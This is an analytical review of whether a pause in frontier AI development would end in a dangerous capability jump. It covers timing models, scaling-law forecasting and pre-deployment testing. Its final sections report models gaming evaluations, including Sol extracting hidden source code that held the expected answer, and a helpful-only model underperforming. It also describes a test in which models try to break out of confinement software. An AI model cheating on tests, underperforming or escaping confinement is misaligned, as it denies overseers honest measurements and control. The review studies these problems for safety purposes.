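Nobody has measured *p*, but Gan's risk model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a guess at something similar. In its main scenario, a month of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. If we treat danger and faults as equivalent, two years of this would give a *p* of about 0.87. Developers could raise *p* to about 0.99 by also giving safety research the computing power that the pause frees from capability research.

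On those figures, a foreseen jump with one round of testing would leave between 1 and 9 per cent of the faults, so it could be better or worse than the steady climb. But Gan chose the monthly rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgement of how much a particular safety policy would reduce risk, and stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive, *p* would be 0.64 with the usual effort and 0.89 with the larger effort, and the foreseen jump would be worse in both cases.

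Gan also calculates what happens if developers use the warning to avoid a jump. They spend a year on safety research alone, then follow the original development schedule a year late, putting all their spare computing power into more safety research. The probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, even though Gan assumes for this case that safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as in the main scenario. This would be hard on customers, who would get no computing power for 30 months.

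These figures are based on the assumption that a month of safety research is as useful with old models as with new ones. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, rejects that assumption, and Belrose would too.

### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if all that matters is how long and how well the people alive today will live. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

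People can also wait, and safety work reduces the risk in the meantime. But every year of waiting costs the lives of about one person in 40, who might otherwise have lived for centuries. In the simplest version of the model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and *P* is about 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent takes eight months to fall to *P*. Faster safety progress makes *P* smaller, so it is worth waiting for a safer system. Without safety progress, waiting does not reduce the risk, and launching at once is the better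 choice in the model unless the risk is above 97 per cent.

Bostrom's fuller model, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lets the rate of safety progress change across two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Researchers have only weaker systems to study and do not know how the real one will work, so they make moderate progress, removing 5 or 10 per cent of the risk each year. In phase 2, the system exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Researchers can examine it, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", and then diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

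The table shows the stages of Phase 2 in one of his scenarios. The last column applies the formula above to each stage.

| Stage | Length | Risk removed per year | Worth waiting while risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 2% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 8% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 32% |
| 2d | no end | 2% | 54% |

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when the system first exists. It falls to 14 per cent by the end of stage 2a and about 10 per cent by the end of stage 2b. Waiting is worthwhile throughout both stages because the risk stays above their thresholds of 2 and 8 per cent. In stage 2c, safety progress is so slow that waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 32 per cent, so the best pause ends when that stage begins, after 1.3 years. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent. Bostrom's full calculation also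 gives less weight to distant years and to additional years in an already long life, but it produces the same pauses for this scenario.

In the model, a short pause once the system exists is often best because the first months with it are worth far more than the same time earlier or later. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker speed up Phase 1 as well, the best plan is often to get through it faster and then pause, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in ten years and would carry a 20 per cent risk if built today, and the best plan is to skip the ten years and then pause for 1.3 years.

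On Bostrom's assumptions, a two-year pause before the system exists removes only 10 to 19 per cent of the risk, while two years with the finished system would remove about half. If we use the first range as *p* in the fault-removal model, a foreseen jump with one round of testing leaves 57 to 63 per cent of the faults, only slightly fewer than the 70 per cent left by an unforeseen jump. With Gan's two-year figure of 87 per cent as *p*, the foreseen jump leaves 9 per cent. The value of foresight therefore depends largely on how well safety research on old models works, and both Bostrom and Gan chose their rates by judgement.

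Bostrom also adds tests that give some information about how risky the system is. The decision-maker begins with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, and runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The best policy is then to decide when to launch based on the test results instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly increases the risk. Bostrom notes that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, so testing without the power to delay a launch would lose this benefit.

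None of these calculations includes an overhang. In them, the risk at launch depends on how much safety work people have done, not on how suddenly the system became capable. Bostrom deals with overhangs separately, in a list of ways a pause could go wrong. The list includes the usual warning that a jump after a pause could be riskier than steady progress, and an extreme case in which the pause lasts until people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

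His preferred pause could also create an overhang. He suggests that the best time to pause may be before developers scale the system to full size. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, a 1.3-year pause would let them scale it up about eight times further than they could have at the start. The system they launched might then differ in important ways from the one researchers had studied.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

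In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the basis of Bostrom's calculation, which counts only people alive today and so leaves out everyone who would never be born if AI killed us all. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves other perspectives for later work, but Häggström calls that a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless-looking conclusions without having to stand by them.

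Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents the people it does count. It measures how long and how well they live, but most people also care about other things, including future generations. He expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom also does not mention consent, and Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

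Bostrom answered similar objections from readers on LessWrong. He said he would not defend the interests of existing people as the only correct standard, but they could be one part of a more complicated view and were worth analysing separately. He said the 97 per cent figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, and does not make such a risk acceptable. He also argued that people can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's point about consent, which matters once anyone uses the results to decide on a launch.

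Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, although this would change the answer a good deal. Bostrom does consider a case in which death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch. The best pause for a system with a 50 per cent risk then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the scenario above. He told readers that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. He saw this as one more reason to pause late, since weaker AI might help bring that progress about.

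To test how much the focus on existing people matters, a reader reran Bostrom's simplest timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from 19 per cent to 6 per cent, and people alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 more years. Even a modest concern for future generations therefore makes the pause much longer. But a longer pause would also build up a much larger overhang, which neither the reader's calculation nor Bostrom's accounts for.

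## Forecasting records: how much of a jump can be known in advance

The jump after a long pause would be easier to prepare for if people knew what it would bring. The day before the pause ended, they could know fairly well when a much stronger model would arrive and could estimate how well it would predict text. They would know much less about what it could do, and even less about how it would behave.

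### The date

If a pause ends on a fixed date, everyone knows when training may resume, but the first new model arrives some months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw 2026, LessWrong). Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns to repeat what scored well. Testers would therefore have at least a few months' notice after the pause ends.

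Some of the rise in capability could come sooner. If the pause had also stopped reinforcement learning on existing models, companies could resume it immediately and improve an old model while the large training run was still under way.

### The size: scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, or strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then averaging the results. A word given a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, and one given 10 per cent adds 2.30.

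A scaling law is a formula that links loss to training compute. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*<sup>−*k*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used, because text is not perfectly predictable. Developers find *E*, *A* and *k* by training several small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

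Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 2.50, 2.20 and 1.99. The first tenfold increase reduced the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, which is 70 per cent as much. If every further tenfold increase brings 70 per cent of the improvement before it, the next two will be worth 0.147 and 0.103, and a model trained with 10,000 units should have a loss of 1.74. (The fitted law is *L* = 1.5 + *C*<sup>−0.155</sup>.)

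A small measurement error has a larger effect the further the forecast extends. If the developer had measured 1.98 for the third model instead of 1.99, the forecast for 10,000 units would have been 1.70, a change of 0.04. The forecast for a million units would have been 1.55 instead of 1.62, a change of 0.07.

Forecasts of this kind can work very well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported predicting the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, using only models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the result was very close. That forecast spanned at least four orders of magnitude of compute, while the extra compute after a two-year pause would span less than one and a half by the estimates given earlier.

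However, OpenAI had trained the small models in the same way as GPT-4. A scaling law describes one recipe, a particular combination of model design, data and training method. After a pause, developers would have new recipes, and the main unknown would be how much better they were. By the earlier arithmetic, a two-year pause could make the next run equivalent to one with 144 to 57,600 times as much compute, depending on how fast algorithms had improved. Under the invented law above, a developer whose best model had used 100 units would get a loss of 1.73 at the low end of that range and 1.59 at the high end. Even with a perfect law, the improvement could be about 50% larger than a cautious forecaster expected.

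### The content: abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Loss is an average over a huge number of words, so it doesn't measure the specific abilities people worry about, such as designing a virus or breaking into a bank. OpenAI's record of forecasting GPT-4's performance on specific tasks was more mixed than its record on loss. Using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, it successfully predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a standard programming test, although GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of the result. GPT-4 answered almost perfectly, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

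Researchers had already begun to argue about such surprises. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, on which smaller models did little better than chance while models above a certain size did far better. It called these abilities emergent because extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the suddenness came from the scoring, since many of the tests gave no credit for a nearly right answer. Rescoring the answers with partial credit showed performance improving smoothly with size.

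A simple calculation shows how all-or-nothing scoring can do this. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get every one right, and its chance of success is the same at each step.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on single steps can rise steadily while success on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. A forecaster who measures single steps can see this coming, but the change is no less sudden for a bank, since a burglar who needs ten steps to rob it gets nothing until the last one is complete. The forecast also has to be very accurate. If forecasters expect 90 per cent accuracy on each of the ten steps and could be wrong by five points either way, the model's success on the whole task could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

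If capabilities climbed steadily, the bank's defenders would see models succeed 3 per cent of the time, then 11, then 35, and could correct their forecast each time. In a jump, the success rate might go from 3 per cent to 60 with no results in between, so the defenders would have only their forecast to rely on.

The calculation also assumes that people know which steps matter. Nobody has a list of those steps for most dangerous abilities, or a table showing which abilities appear at which loss. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

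### Predicting particular abilities

Some researchers have since tried to build that table for ordinary tests. In a study presented in 2025, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models that together used 1 per cent of the compute of the two large models whose scores they wanted to predict. They predicted each large model's loss on a task, then used that loss to predict its score. On four multiple-choice tests, their predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores for both large models. Their errors were larger on tests where scores fluctuated during training.

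Those four tests were favourable cases. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data on many tasks and found that scores closely followed a simple scaling trend only 39 per cent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely.

Both studies dealt with models that had only been through pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But he adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which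 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The leading models have been gaining about 17 points a year on this index, so the difference between the two scores equals more than a year of progress.

Ivanov tried to allow for this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He predicted the index scores of 19 downloadable models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss after pretraining and their release date. Together, these accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (likely range 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best downloadable models improved overall.

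If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capability would still rise by about 14 points during a two-year pause that capped only loss. That rise would give defenders practice and leave a smaller jump for later. But the 90 per cent figure measures how well a line fits models that already existed, not how well it would have predicted models two years ahead.

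Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to a real test of forecasting. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability, then checked each against later results, mainly from the following six months. On three measures, the best forecast came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models had brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, progress did not speed up.

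Nobody could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed. Forecasters who extended the old line in early 2024 would have missed both the jump and the faster pace after it, and they could not have known that coding and mathematics would speed up while the fourth measure did not. If researchers made an equally important discovery during a pause, forecasts based on pre-pause models would miss its effects in the same way.

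### The break of 2026

Even loss, the most predictable of these quantities, has recently departed from its trend. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the company's record of loss, hoping that developers would agree on common limits. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in their training data.

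METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and the Swedish news site Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

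Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in compute improved the loss by less than the one before, so a developer whose compute grows at a constant rate should see smaller and smaller gains. A sharp acceleration means that either the recipe or the growth rate of compute changed.

OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On LessWrong, gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research in one go, and then used the extra computing power it had built up in the meantime. That would be a small, accidental version of a pause followed by a jump. This fits fairly well with Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although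 they came out almost three years apart.

If gw is right, developers can recover much of the progress they missed within months, so the catch-up share may be high, but one case is not enough to estimate it. OpenAI's rivals kept improving their own pretraining during those two years, and OpenAI could hire their staff and read what they published, while a pause that bound every company would leave no company ahead for the others to learn from.

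The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from OpenAI's choice to measure loss on code, because newer models train on more of it. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, since measuring loss on web pages instead of code made little difference for the 19 downloadable models. General measures of capability also show no matching break. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest a possible reason, which is that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so gains there can raise test scores while loss hardly moves. OpenAI may have made most of its progress that way until 2025 and relied more on pretraining in 2026, with total progress rising fairly smoothly throughout.

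A sudden, large drop in loss may therefore mean only a modest jump in ability if other kinds of progress slow at the same time. After a general pause that had held back both kinds of progress, both would resume together.

Breaks in the capability measures are hard to interpret too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people explained the later change by saying that AI had begun to speed up AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it should not simply be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later. The first explanation implies further acceleration, while the second implies steady progress at the new rate. A forecaster at the end of a pause would have to choose between explanations like these without any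 new frontier models to test them.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters use judgement as well as formulas. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Todd writes about AI and had been more bullish than most. The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The time horizon is METR's measure of the longest task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

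| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent in 2030, but models reached roughly that level more than three years earlier. Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a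 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Some other forecasts were more accurate. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, his own figure of six hours for the time horizon seemed on track, and he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

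In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise: going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. He could see where he had gone wrong because new models kept appearing. During a pause on frontier training, a forecaster could keep making the same two mistakes for years.

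On the other hand, Todd and others were wrong partly because they misjudged the speed of progress. A pause with a fixed end reduces that problem, but not the uncertainty about algorithms.

Forecasters also disagree about what the same data mean. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that the fastest growth was already over, whereas METR had found exponential growth. In April the horizon reached the level most forecasters had expected by December, which does not look like a slowdown. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written at about the same time, reports that a model reached a horizon of about 12 hours (here with 50 per cent reliability) within the first months of 2026, when its author's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours.

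That forecaster did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long a person would need for them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model with a measured horizon of 12 hours might have a true horizon of 5 hours or 28. People trying to forecast a jump would therefore be unsure of current capabilities as well as the size of the jump.

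### Forecasting across a pause

An ordinary forecast looks one or two models ahead, to systems built much like the current ones. A forecast made at the end of a pause has to cover all the progress that would otherwise have come through intermediate models, and the new model would use algorithms that nobody had tried at that size. Tests on small models could underestimate the gains from the scale-dependent algorithms that Forethought describes.

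Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a cap on loss, like Plan A, would leave companies with a store of unused algorithms. The companies would know what they had in reserve, but governments and banks would know only if somebody made the companies tell them. OpenAI did not show outsiders its losses until November 2026, about nine months after its pretraining began improving at the faster rate.

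A cap on loss would also give companies a reason to make their losses look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch a trick this crude, but subtler ones would be harder to spot, and forecasters would then have misleading figures.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the world gradually, thinks good measurement would give plenty of warning. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of METR, he said that if there was no early warning sign, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured enough of the right things. Cotra asked what should happen if the first proper trial showed that AI could already talk schoolchildren through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped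 that earlier tests would have shown the ability approaching. A jump makes Cotra's case more likely, because testers might find nothing alarming in the last trial before the pause and then find the complete ability in the first trial after it.

One answer is to let developers keep training small models during the pause and require them to publish the results. They could then fit a scaling law to each new training recipe. Suppose the rules allow runs up to a hundredth the size of the largest pre-pause run, and the first run after the pause is 25 times the size of that pre-pause run. Forecasters would have to extrapolate across a factor of 2,500. OpenAI extrapolated across a factor of 10,000 when it predicted GPT-4's loss, so a good forecast of loss seems possible if developers settle on a recipe early enough to test it.

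Forecasting abilities after the pause would require extrapolating further than anyone has reliably done. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute, and Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts spanned a factor of about 100, on easy tests. If developers could use new methods in runs as large as the biggest before the pause, forecasters would have to extrapolate only 25-fold. But those runs would produce models stronger than any from before the pause, so this would release part of the jump early, one step at a time. That might be wise, though it is a looser pause than many supporters have in mind.

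Very small runs are less informative. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data of each year, and trained small models on the combinations. At the largest size they tried, perhaps a millionth of the size of GPT-4's run, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold in six years, or a little less than twofold a year. The lowest of the published estimates cited earlier, threefold a year, would give more than 700-fold over the same six years. Some of the difference may come from companies' secret methods or from measurement noise, which Patel and Han acknowledge. But some of the gains may appear only in larger runs, in which case a forecaster relying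 on tiny models would underestimate the jump.

Small runs can also make the jump larger, because the experiments that forecasters use to judge a new algorithm are the same ones researchers use to find and improve it. Larsen and colleagues would like limits on algorithmic research in pretraining so that unused progress doesn't build up. A government that limits experiments more strictly would make the jump smaller but also harder to predict.

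### Abilities and motives

All these methods forecast what a model can do. Scaling laws are almost no help in predicting whether it will be honest or will try to keep people from switching it off. As Kaplan explains, developers teach models to be honest and harmless during reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. Two developers could start from the same pretrained model, with the same loss, and end up with systems that behave quite differently.

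Abilities also tend to change in a predictable direction. More compute usually makes a model better at mathematics, so forecasters argue about how much better and how soon. Nobody has found a similar rule for motives. A stronger model might understand instructions better and follow them more faithfully, or it might get better at earning high scores by deceiving the people who grade it. The hindsight neglect task shows that a trend across several model sizes can reverse at the next size, even when the questions are simple and, unlike questions about motives, have known right answers.

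Researchers have had more success in forecasting behaviour once a model exists. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic used a limited number of test questions to estimate how often a model would do something harmful when asked up to a thousand times as many. Such an estimate could warn a developer that a fault too rare to show up in testing will appear once millions of people use the model. But the method only forecasts the behaviour of the model being tested, so it could not forecast a jump before a pause ends, when the new model would not yet exist.

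## Studies of testing: what a regime already in place can catch

If nobody can forecast how a new model will behave, people have to test it. Supporters of a pause can argue that the tests would be ready before the model was. Those tests would make a jump less dangerous only if they were hard enough for a model much stronger than any their designers had seen, and if testers had the staff, computing power and time with the model to run them. Somebody would also have to decide in advance which results are bad enough to act on, and have the power to delay a model that produced them.

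*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how these parts could work together. Developers test each leading model for dangerous abilities. If one fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models, and other developers stop similar work once they hear of the failure. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Developers could do this voluntarily, or the law could require it. Alaga and Schuett did not propose a score that should count as failure, though they called choosing one among the most important and difficult parts of the scheme. The score would have to be strict enough to catch dangerous models without halting useful work on harmless ones.

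### One testing round, step by step

Testing can begin before training ends. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company saves snapshots of a model at several points during training and tests them along the way. It bases its final judgement on the version it plans to release and on the trend across the snapshots.

Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Models refuse many dangerous questions, and a refusal lowers a test score just as a wrong answer does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how involved in making biological weapons. Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026, scored 63 per cent, well below the expert score of 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But it had refused many of the questions, and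 its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual safeguards, though Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed.

The way testers phrase a question can also hide an ability. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 per cent by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Testers who left out those words would have badly underestimated the model's ability to solve such problems.

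Short tests can miss some abilities. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without any hints. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. A tester who had stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two teams used different targets and methods, but someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have put Astra below the threshold that OpenAI decided it had crossed. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what the model can do.

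Automated tests cannot cover everything, so developers also hire experts to work with the model and rate how much it helps. Anthropic asked specialists to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 and score its usefulness from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it a 0.

The developer then compares this evidence with its capability thresholds, which often requires judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the top level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and released it with stronger safeguards.

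Finally, the developer fixes what it can and tests again. For GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for prompts that would defeat the safeguards in general. When someone reports a way past the safeguards, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes it and retests. Fixing and retesting continue after release.

### How long testers get

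Developers seldom publish how long a whole round takes, but they and their outside testers sometimes say how long the outside testing lasted. The table gives some examples. The last is from OpenAI, and the rest are from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen used an AI model to compile the list from public documents and then checked parts of it, so it may contain mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body, SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks, and Apollo Research tests models for deception.

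| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

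The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days of evaluation for most serious risks, and none of these evaluations lasted that long. The longest, METR's evaluation of GPT-5, produced preliminary results six days before the model's release, which left little time to fix any problems. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop.

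Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer access lets testers design tests for the particular model, repeat them and correct their errors. For models whose abilities have risen sharply, they recommend deeper access, including permission to examine a model's internal workings and retrain copies of it. Most outside testers can only ask a model questions and read its answers. A government could require better access during a pause, which is one of the clearer ways foresight would help.

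A known restart date could also make the shortage of time worse. If five developers resume training on the same day, their first models may be ready at about the same time, and all five will want the same few testers. A team that tests one model at a time, at four weeks each, would need 20 weeks. If capabilities rose steadily instead, the releases would be more spread out.

### Tests that the next model outgrows

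Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation is common even without a pause. When OpenAI tested Astra, it dropped two hacking tests it had used on earlier models because the tests were saturated. It also ran ExploitBench, in which a model must attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, and Astra scored 100 per cent at the lowest effort setting.

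Some of that score may have come from memorization. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI made a new version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

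New tests can saturate immediately. OpenAI added SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out how 262 programs function without seeing their source code. Given four attempts at each, Sol solved 69 per cent and Astra 99 per cent. From Sol's score alone, a test designer could reasonably have expected SRE-Bench to remain useful for more than one generation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), a study of what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, found a similar pattern across 37 tests. GPT-5.5, released in April, had saturated four of them, and Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten.

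Harder tests are possible. In another new OpenAI test, models try to break out of software similar to what OpenAI uses to confine them. Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. That test would still be useful for a somewhat stronger model, though perhaps not for one that came after a two-year jump.

Saturation is less dangerous if a regime treats every saturated test as a crossed threshold, since a perfect score on a hacking test still shows that a model is good at hacking. Developers do not always do this. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range linked to its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets.

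Cheating can make a result even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, this time at 50 per cent reliability. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended mostly on how it counted cases of cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Likely range |
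|---|---|---|
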